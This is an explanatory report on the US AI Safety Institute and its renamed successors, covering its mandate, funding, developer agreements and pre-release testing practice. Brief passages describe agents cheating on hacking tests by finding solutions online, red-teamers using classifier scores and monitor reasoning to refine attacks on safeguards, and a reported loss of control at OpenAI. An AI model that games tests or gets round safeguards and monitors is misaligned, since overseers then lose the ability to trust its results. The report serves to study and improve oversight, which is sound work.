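# The US AI Safety Institute: its mission, its goals and how its tests could support regulatory approval

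## What the institute is, what it has been called and what powers it has

The US AI Safety Institute is a small federal office that tests artificial intelligence and writes guidance on how others should test it. It works mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. It opened under President Biden in November 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It has been the same office within NIST under all three names, so "the institute" is the least confusing name for it.

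### Why a measurement agency

NIST exists so that people who measure the same thing get the same answer. The menu on *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's topic page for AI, lists services that include instrument calibration, time services, laboratory accreditation and reference materials. The page dates from 2017, but its title dates from the autumn of 2026. A reference material is a sample whose properties NIST has already measured with great care. NIST has sold peanut butter as a reference material, for example. A food laboratory measures the fat in the peanut butter and compares its result with NIST's figure to check whether its instruments are accurate. Laboratories do this because customers and regulators trust a number more when it traces back to a common reference.

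AI testing had no common standard in 2023, so two companies could each call a model safe after measuring quite different things, and outsiders had no way to compare them. NIST's May 2024 release, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, presented the institute as an extension of the agency's long-standing work on AI. It listed a lack of standardized metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped testing methods among the problems to solve. NIST had also published a voluntary guide to managing AI risk in January 2023, so it already had staff and industry contacts.

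Another attraction was probably that a company takes less risk in showing an unreleased model to an agency that cannot punish it than to a regulator. This is an inference from how NIST works, not a reason the agency gave. The drawback is that the agency can do little on its own authority about what it finds.

### From the first order to the third name

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. It gave the Commerce Department many tasks and required developers of the very largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Days later, his administration announced the institute at an international summit on AI safety in Britain, where Britain also set up its own institute. The US institute's purpose, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work*, was to help the department carry out its tasks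 under the order. In February 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became the first director, and the government formed a consortium of more than 200 companies and other organizations around the institute. The institute received its first budget, $10 million, in March and released a mission document in May.

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it. Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described the Biden policies as "overreaching and harmful". The revocation ended the reporting duty for large developers, but it did not abolish the institute, because the order's text had not created it. The Commerce Department had set it up as an office of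 NIST.

The institute's name first changed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI, dropping the word "safety". He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In June 10 slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) said the center would continue to operate within the agency and act as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

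The administration hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, stepped down after three months. In July, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in.

The second change of name came from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026. It replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in the language of the executive branch. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, agencies must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, attributed the change to worry in Washington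 and Silicon Valley about a public backlash against AI and data centers. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

NIST had retitled its AI topic page by September 30. The exact day on which CAISI became CAISSI is less clear. The September order evidently prompted the change, and the new name was in use by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The change was not a plain substitution of "SI" for "AI", which would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

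In the order, "superintelligence" (SI) means whatever US law already defines as AI, Stanciuc explains, and that definition is broad enough to include a program that scores loan applications. The name can mislead newcomers because researchers use it for an AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. So NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft announced on November 24 and open for comments, covers the same "uplift" that testers discussed before the order, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other means they have.

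The center's place in the government has become less settled. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, wrote that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The AP account, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), includes critics who fear that political staff could alter or mute the center's findings, and others who think that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's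 funding.

According to the same account, the center had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking since August why it no longer released reports on particular AI systems. The November draft shows that the center still publishes some work, but the draft is guidance on method and doesn't report how any particular model performed.

### What it can and cannot do

The institute cannot license a model, fine a developer or block a release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, none of which compels a company to do anything. The center is to develop guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards, establish voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, assess foreign systems, and coordinate with other agencies.

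A developer therefore decides whether the institute can test a model before its release, and whether to release the model regardless of the results. Once an open-weight model is released, the institute can test it without anyone's agreement because anyone may download its parameters. In 2026 it assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

ABC News compares this with how cars are regulated. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards. The institute can run comparable tests on AI models if developers give it access, and it can publish the results, but it cannot prescribe standards.

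NIST's voluntary guidance can become binding, but only when someone else with authority adopts it. NIST issued its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as optional advice for companies, and in 2017 an executive order required federal agencies to use it. A buyer can also write a NIST document into a contract, or a legislature can write one into a statute.

The institute has no statute of its own, so two administrations could create it and twice rename it without a vote in Congress. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would put it into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. As far as the public record shows, Congress had not changed the institute's legal status by early December 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal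 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The provisions Roll Call reported cover the center's existence, name, staff and money, but do not include a power to compel tests.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes further, though its duties would fall on developers. Obernolte and colleagues proposed it on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the largest developers would face independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. A month later the bill still awaited its first committee vote, and Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one member was pressing for that vote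 in September. Separately, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 deals with models of high cyber capability and rests on presidential authority alone.

### Models, systems and agents

Training produces a model, a very large set of numbers (parameters) that turn an input, usually text, into an output. People almost always use a model as part of a system, which also includes standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, the interface and the operator's monitoring. The difference between model and system matters to testers because a filter can block an answer that the model alone would have given.

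An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or email. The software that gives it those tools, along with memory and instructions, is its scaffold. If a model is asked to find a weakness in a company's network, in a plain chat window it can only describe what to try. With a scaffold that includes a command line, it can try an approach, read the error message and try another. Testing the model in the chat window would therefore reveal little about the agent, even though the parameters are identical.

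Much of the testing is either benchmarking or red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so the scores of different models can be compared. In red-teaming, people or other models attack the system as an enemy would and change tactics as they learn. The term comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the opponent. Red-teaming produces examples of failure rather than a score, and a red team that finds none may have run out of time or ideas.

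### Testing, evaluation, validation and verification

Government engineers call this kind of work TEVV, short for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Testing means putting a system through a procedure and recording what happens. Evaluation means judging whether the result is good enough, and for what purpose. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use.

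People often confuse verification with validation. A family might order a wheelchair ramp from a drawing that fixes its length, width and slope. The carpenter verifies the finished ramp by measuring it and finding that every dimension matches the drawing. But the ramp fails validation if the slope in the drawing is too steep for the grandmother to get up in her chair. A ramp two centimeters off the drawing might fail verification but still pass validation. Rolling a heavy load up the ramp and noting how far the boards bend would be a test, and deciding whether they bend too far for daily use would be an evaluation.

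Both checks need something to check against, and engineers have very little of that for a general-purpose model. Developers train a frontier model on enormous quantities of data rather than building it to a detailed design, and some of its abilities surprise them. Several developers publish documents on how their models should behave, which are the nearest thing to a specification, but these consist largely of prose about good judgment. A tester can verify a narrow rule, such as that the model refuses a certain kind of request. Verifying the whole document is much harder because the possible inputs have no practical limit and the same input can produce different outputs on different tries.

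Validation is difficult because one model has so many uses. It may draft a will, tutor a child, repair a server and help somebody break into another. Evidence that it tutors well is almost no help in judging whether it can assist a break-in. The developer may not know how the model will be used, since other companies build products on top of it. The institute is most concerned with uses that no honest customer intends, and examiners testing for them hope to find that the model is not capable. NIST directs the center's national-security evaluations toward demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

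Engineers can still verify and validate an AI system if they limit the test to one use, one system with its scaffold and safeguards, and a requirement the system must meet, all fixed before the test begins. For example, a company might require that its customer-service agent never send an account number to an outside address. A tester can verify that the agent has the controls its designers specified, then validate it by checking whether it sends account numbers outside under realistic attack. The result applies only to that agent in that job. If the company later gives the same model a command line, the tester has to start again.

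## The stated mission and goals, and how to judge whether they are met

The institute explained its purpose in May 2024 in a short strategy titled *Vision, Mission, and Strategic Goals*. Its mission was to advance the science and practice of AI safety and get others to adopt them, covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Two later mandates have replaced the strategy, but they list duties and give few reasons, so the 2024 document is still the best source for the argument that a government office should test AI models.

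### The argument of 2024

The strategy starts from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The U.S. Department of Commerce repeated both when it announced the strategy.

The claim that benefits depend on safety is largely a claim about how customers behave. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at a Washington think tank, that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation." For example, a hospital that trusts a model will buy it, and that money will help pay for a better one.

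The claim that safety depends on science reflects how little anyone could measure. The strategy cited missing metrics, weak testing methods, and poor coordination within the United States and between countries. Kelly told CSIS that even developers often could not explain why a model produced a particular output, and that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked best. Laboratories, research institutes and nonprofits were each publishing their own views of good practice.

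The institute set itself three goals. The first was to advance the science of AI safety through technical research, on subjects such as detecting AI-generated images and protecting models from misuse, and by testing advanced models, systems and agents, in some cases before their release. The second was to improve safety practice by publishing metrics, evaluation tools, benchmarks, and guidelines for reducing the risks that testers find. The third was to support the wider community by encouraging others to use this guidance and by leading an international network on the science of AI safety.

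Kelly described research, testing and guidance as a cycle in which each informs the others. Suppose testers give an agent hacking puzzles and it does surprisingly well. They read the logs and discover that it found the solutions on the web. Researchers then work out how to detect this kind of cheating, and the institute publishes advice on it. A company that follows the advice notices an agent cheating in a new way and reports it, so the institute changes its tests. The cycle stops if the testers keep no logs, if the advice takes two years to appear or if the company doesn't report what it found.

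Kelly also gave this reason for combining the three jobs in one office. She said AI changes too fast for guidance that an agency issues once and never updates. The federal government usually separates these jobs. For instance, the National Science Foundation pays for basic research, and the highway safety agency tests cars.

### Which links of the chain hold

The strategy offers no data for its claimed chain from safety to innovation. Some of the chain is common sense, as Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, showed when he pointed out that few people would buy an electric car with a 10% chance of bursting into flames. But car buyers hear about fires, while people outside an AI company may not be able to tell that a model has become safer. Greater safety will therefore increase trust only if somebody publishes believable results.

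People also adopt AI without waiting for such results. ChatGPT already had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, when the institute opened. The chain is more plausible for a hospital or a bank, which could lose patients or deposits, than for someone who wants a recipe.

A more serious weakness is that customers care mostly about harm to themselves. If a criminal uses a model to break into a water company, the attack harms the company and its customers, who may never have used the model. The developer's own customers can still reasonably trust the model to write their emails. So the market rewards developers less for preventing misuse than for preventing errors. Kelly's other argument for government testing fits this case better. She told CSIS that preventing threats to national security and public safety is a core job of government, and that the government has experts on weapons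 and cyberattacks whom companies lack.

The last link, from adoption to innovation, is hard to test. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) notes that there is no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. She also warns that innovation can happen without standards, and that one product may draw on several, which makes it hard to credit any one. Lane, an emerita professor at New York University, wrote the report as a contractor for NIST, and it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views.

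The strategy compares AI with aviation and medicines, two industries that people trust partly because of safety rules. History gives the comparison some support. American aviation companies lobbied for federal safety rules in the 1920s because frightened passengers were bad for business. But the institute, unlike the regulators of those industries, cannot keep a product off the market. The products also differ. An aircraft has one main job, and a crash is hard to hide. A drug company seeks approval for particular uses, and the pill stays the same afterwards. A general-purpose model has many uses, its developer may update it every few weeks, and a victim of misuse may never learn that a model was involved. The comparison also doesn't prove that safety rules always speed up innovation. Economists have argued since the 1970s that the stricter American drug law of 1962 reduced the number of new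 medicines.

Testing can still be useful, but a rise in AI sales is poor evidence that the institute has succeeded, because sales can rise for many other reasons.

### How the mandate changed

The main change to the goals came in June 2025, when the Commerce Department first renamed the institute and replaced the strategy's goals with six duties. The current list, on NIST's page for CAISSI, is almost the same text, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory.

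| Subject | 2024 strategy | Mandate since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Advanced models, systems and agents, across a wide range of risks | Unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Guidance | Guidelines on evaluation and on reducing risk | Guidelines on measuring and improving security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Developers | Voluntary cooperation on tests | Voluntary agreements; industry's main contact in the government |
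| Individual rights | Included | Absent |
| Human oversight of AI | Included | Absent |
| Effects on society | Included | Absent |
| Foreign models | No separate duty | Assess their capabilities and adoption, and look for backdoors and covert influence |
| Other countries | Lead a network on the science of safety | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of standards |

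The new mandate directs the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks" but doesn't define them. The phrase presumably means risks that a tester can show in an experiment, for example by having a model break into a practice network. Losing control of an AI system would once have been hard to count as demonstrable, since most discussion of it was theoretical. Then in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a loss of control, followed by the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Representative Jay Obernolte told FedScoop that the episode underscored the urgency of the center's mission.

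The mandate lists cyber, biological and chemical risks only as examples, so the institute is free to work on loss of control as well. It has done some such work: NIST's list of the institute's news includes a document from autumn 2026 on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of models. But the mandate does not require this work, so outsiders would have little ground for complaint if the institute stopped doing it.

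Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the narrowing as freeing companies. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). This argument is weak as it stands because the institute's guidance had always been voluntary.

A better argument is that a small office should measure what it can measure well. Testers who disagree about politics are much more likely to agree on whether a model exploited a software flaw than on whether it treated a group of people fairly. A government finding on fairness would quickly look partisan. The government also knows things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not.

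Some people who wanted strong AI safety policy accepted the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He asked Congress to give the center enough money and authority.

Paulo Carvao of Harvard's Kennedy School disagreed, arguing that the renaming marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to a vision "prioritizing innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all" (Carvao, 2025).

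The mandates support part of each view. As Carson said, the testing survived, and it covers areas where mistakes could kill many people. Carvao is right that the priorities changed, and the clearest sign is the duty to resist foreign regulation. A laboratory that measures the weaknesses of Chinese models while its parent department promotes American ones has a conflict of interest, even if every measurement is correct. It can reduce suspicion of bias by publishing its methods and applying the same tests to American models.

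NIST still works on some of the subjects that were removed from the institute's mandate. For example, it has a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. A reader who finds nothing from the institute on society or individual rights can check that program before concluding that NIST has dropped those subjects.

### Checking the testing and research

The goal of advancing the science is easier to judge when broken into specific questions. Which models did the institute test, and did it test them before release? Did it publish enough for another laboratory to repeat the work? Did the results change how it tested the next model? Did anyone make a different decision because of the results?

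NIST's list gives partial answers. It includes a pre-release test of a model, done jointly with the British institute when the office was still the US AI Safety Institute. It also includes tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026, all from Chinese companies. The choice of Chinese models fits the new mandate and may also reflect access, since these models are open-weight. The institute may well have tested unreleased American models and kept the results private. If so, the companies may have learned something, but outsiders cannot check the method and other laboratories cannot improve on it.

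People most often forget to ask whether a test changed a decision. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute for evaluating AI advised testers with little time or money to start by establishing which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. The American institute has at least one arrangement in which its tests could inform a decision. In 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies use AI models. The tests will have had a visible effect if GSA keeps a model off the platform because of them, but they have probably achieved little there if it accepts every model whatever the score.

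### How to tell whether a standard works

Lane explains why counting publications isn't enough to judge whether the institute is meeting its goal of improving practice. The institute and its NIST colleagues have produced a growing series of guidance documents under the label NIST AI 800, which a supporter could cite as progress.

Lane divides the life of a standard into inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and goals. Inputs include experts' time and earlier research. Drafting and debate are activities, and the published document is an output. Outcomes are changes among the people the standard was written for, above all whether they adopt it. The goals, which take longer to reach, are faster innovation, lower costs and trustworthy AI systems. Standards bodies control the process until publication, and many treat publication as the end. But Lane writes that "a standard is not inherently valuable",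 and one that nobody uses has no effect.

Adoption is hard to measure, but Lane suggests counting downloads and citations, surveying likely users, and checking whether published documents follow the standard. The last of these is probably the best check for AI testing, because developers publish reports on their models and a reader can count how many follow a given recommendation. Downloads are much weaker evidence, since people download many documents that they never read.

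Adoption still does not prove that the standard made a difference. For that, Lane wants a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Imagine a standard that tells developers to state how many attempts a model had at each task. Before it appears, 30% of reports from the companies that later adopt it include the number. A year later, 70% do. The standard seems to have added 40 percentage points. But among companies that ignored it, the share also rose, from 30% to 55%, because customers had started to ask. The better estimate is the difference between the two changes:

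effect = (70 − 30) − (55 − 30) = 15 percentage points

This method, called difference in differences, works only if both groups would have changed at the same pace without the standard. That is doubtful when the standard is voluntary, because the companies that adopt it may be the careful ones, which were going to improve anyway. The 15-point estimate might then be too high. It might also be too low, if the other companies copied the adopters.

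An evaluator also needs figures from before the standard came out, and Lane advises collecting them in advance. Starting late does less harm than usual in AI testing, because old model reports are often still online. She would have outsiders do the evaluation, with help from the people the standard affects.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a good case to try this on, because most of its results are still to come. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the institute launched it on February 17, 2026, so that agents could act securely for their users and work with one another's software. It has three parts: helping industry write standards and lead in international standards bodies, encouraging open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents. Identity matters because a bank, for example, has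 to verify whose agent is requesting a transfer and what the owner has allowed it to do.

NIST promised research, guidelines and other products "in the months ahead". It asked the public for comments on agent security by March 9 and on agent identity by April 2, and it planned meetings from April on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. In Lane's terms, these are inputs and activities. NIST's list of the institute's news shows no agent standard from the following nine months. Industry standards often take years, so this isn't strong evidence of failure. But agents have been changing from month to month, and Lane mentions slow development as a reason people may ignore a standard when it appears.

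Readers could judge the initiative in 2027 by whether it has published a protocol or standard, which companies have built it into their agents, and whether those agents resist attacks better than other companies' agents. The last question is the most important and the hardest to answer, because somebody would have to run the same attacks on both groups of agents, preferably starting now.

### The consortium and the international network

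The goal of supporting a wider community produced two organizations, and both have since lost the word "safety" from their names.

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and it grew to about 280 members, including AI developers, universities, civil society groups, and health care and finance companies. Kelly told CSIS that the members helped the institute improve its tests and guidance and spread the results. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, including of American AI.

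It has six task groups:

- One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards on testing and evaluation that NIST then hands to private standards bodies.
- Another builds tools for assessing risks and effects, for NIST's own program on the subject.
- A third collects the open questions in the science of evaluation.
- A fourth works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office, on false information, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks in language models.
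- A fifth makes templates for describing data, models, systems and tests.
- The sixth restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security.

NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which implies that they had slowed or stopped. Under the rules on the same page, members may describe their role publicly only in a set statement of a few sentences, may repost NIST's own announcements, and must send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance. These limits are understandable, since a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a seal of approval, and the set statement says that NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium. But because of the limits, members' public praise or silence is almost no evidence of whether the consortium works. The zero drafts are better evidence, because a reader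 can compare a draft with the standard that a private body later publishes and see how much of it survived.

The international network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised to advance AI safety and help governments and societies understand the risks of advanced AI. When the members met in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member, although the goal in the 2024 strategy had been for the American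 institute to lead.

The network has remained active since then, despite its change of name. It published a list of key practices and open questions in February 2026. At its 2026 meeting in Seoul, it announced its first full guidance document, which is for independent testers. According to UK AISI, the document covers defining a test's purpose, choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's best performance and keeping logs. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American document on automated tests.

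This is some of the best evidence that the institute's guidance has spread. By Lane's standard, it shows that others who write guidance have adopted the document, and the next step would be to find testers who changed their methods because of it. A stricter check would be to have two of the network's institutes test the same model and compare their results. If they follow the same guidance and their results still differ widely, the guidance leaves out something important.

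### Money and staff

The institute's budget has hardly grown since 2024, although its duties have expanded. For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work. Federal Budget IQ quotes the institute's share as "up to $10,000,000", which is a maximum with no guaranteed minimum.

Other sources give higher figures because they count different things. The think tank IFP put the total for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology. Budget slides from NIST (2026) list a base of $11 million and a request of $28 million for fiscal 2027. The same request would cut NIST's overall laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The institute relies on expertise from those laboratories, so it could lose some of that help even if its own budget grows.

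The request is close to IFP's estimate of $26 million a year for a "limited" center that runs basic evaluations and writes baseline standards. It is far below the $100 million in the amendment that Obernolte withdrew and that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported, according to FedScoop. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also says the government's current capacity is insufficient and proposes an enlarged center with its own high-security computers.

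These estimates differ mainly because they assume different jobs for the institute. If a specialist costs about $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, the current budget of $10 million pays for roughly 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Many of those people could earn far more at the companies whose models they test. Kelly still managed to recruit some of them, including her head of safety, Paul Christiano, who had helped invent a widely used method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. But in an office of this size, one or two departures can end a line of testing. Anyone judging the institute should therefore ask how many people can run a biology or cyber evaluation today, and how many of them were there a year ago.

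## Getting access to a model before release

The institute needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and it has announced agreements for this purpose with five developers.

### The agreements

US AISI announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. The two sides would also research ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company that broke its promise and launched a model without showing it to the institute would not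 have broken the law.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that the agreements fulfilled a July 2025 pledge and came as officials grew alarmed by the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to match the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. The new agreements cover tests before and after release and support testing in classified settings. The 2024 announcement promised research "across a range of risk areas", while the 2026 one concentrates on national security and on how American AI compares with foreign AI.

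Microsoft's part is described in the most detail. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, it includes looking for unexpected behavior and ways the models could be misused, and building shared datasets and procedures for testing. Microsoft made a parallel agreement with the British institute, which also covers how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations, according to UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. The American institute's mandate does not include that subject.

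The government has not disclosed the detailed terms, so outsiders don't know how many days of access a developer promises, which models count as "major", or whether a company can veto publication. A developer can presumably withhold a particular version or an internal document as well as a whole model.

Most results are private too. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, but NIST has published only a handful. Companies have good reason to keep unreleased products secret, but the government has also been secretive about the arrangements themselves. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week, without explanation. Senator Budd's office (2026) later released a letter to two White House officials about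 reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo expected the testing itself to continue.

### What to ask the developer for

A developer that agrees to a test still has to decide what to hand over, and its choices affect what the result means.

A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, may be ready weeks before the launch. Testing it leaves time to fix what the testers find, but the developer keeps training the model, so its abilities may change. If the checkpoint solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks and the released model solves 35%, a report on the checkpoint will understate what the released model can do. Testing the final model avoids this problem, but testers may receive it only days before a launch that the company has already advertised. They can get some of both benefits by debugging their tests on a checkpoint and saving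 the full run for the final model.

Testers also need to know whether a model's safeguards are on. If a model with safeguards refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers nearly everything, and NIST says they frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Testing such a version shows what the model can do, but a tester who also wants to know what an ordinary user could get from the product has to test the version with safeguards too.

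Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the two institutes a range of model versions, from unprotected to fully guarded. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then refine it against the more protected ones. They also saw the scores from Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that flag harmful text, so they could tell when an attack was getting closer to success.

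Extensive help from the developer can make a system look easier to break than it is. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company switched off account bans for British testers and let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors. The testers found some flaws that would have been much harder for an outsider to find. A good report therefore states what help the testers had, and ideally the testers repeat their best attacks without it.

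A tester can either use the model through an interface or hold its weights, which are the model's parameters. With an interface, the developer runs the model on its own computers and the tester sends questions. This costs little and keeps the weights safe from theft, but the tester has to trust that the developer is running the version it promised. With the weights, a tester can retrain the model to see how easily its refusals disappear, or study the calculations inside it. The tester then needs powerful computers and very good security, which would be expensive for such a small office. The published accounts of the agreements don't mention any developer handing over its model's weights.

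Longer access generally produces better tests, because testers need time to learn how a system works. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the release of two products that summer. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI changed its defenses as the testers found flaws. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration can be more valuable than a single test before a launch. But testers who work with a developer for a long time may come to see the system much as its makers do. Adding a few new testers for the final round would help.

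### When both sides have secrets

Access through an interface also exposes the tester's confidential questions, because they pass through the developer's computers. If some of them end up in the training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on them. Giving the tester the model's weights solves that problem but exposes the developer's most valuable property.

In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. ExecutiveGov reports that OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyze non-public information without seeing it. Typically, the owner keeps the data on its own computer, and a researcher sends a program to run on it. The owner approves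 the program and returns only the result.

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well an unreleased model summarizes patients' records. It can't send the records to the developer, and the developer won't send the weights to the hospital. A private evaluation would run the model on the records in a protected computer where neither side could read the other's material. Both would learn the result, for example that 94% of the summaries were correct.

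Testers often discover that a task is broken by reading what the model did. If they see only the 94% score, they may never notice that the grading program accepted blank summaries. The agreement is for research, and NIST's examples are about workers' productivity, so it isn't evidence that the institute already tests frontier models for dangerous abilities in this way.

### Classified tests and the TRAINS taskforce

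Testers may need government secrets to evaluate a model's answers about weapons. Grading an answer about how to build a nuclear weapon requires knowing the right answer, and much of that knowledge is classified, so NIST's computer scientists can't be expected to have it.

The institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 to bring in specialists and equipment from other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members from outside the Commerce Department: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chairs the group, and the members work together to develop tests and carry out red-teaming on risks including nuclear,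 chemical, biological, cyber and military ones. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

TRAINS lets the institute borrow a weapons expert for a month instead of hiring one. But the expert's employer may want them back just when a developer offers a model. An agency may also test a model itself. Defense One (2026) reported in May that the NSA had been testing Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from full release.

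Classified testing lets experts ask realistic questions, but few outsiders can check the results. Even the developer's own engineers may not be allowed to see why the model failed. An open test with harmless stand-in tasks is easier to repeat and criticize, although a model's skill at those tasks may not carry over to the real ones. Where possible, testers should run both kinds of test and publish the open one.

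### The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published one of the most detailed public accounts of testing a model before release. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Today's models are far more capable, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the report shows what two government teams could do with brief access.

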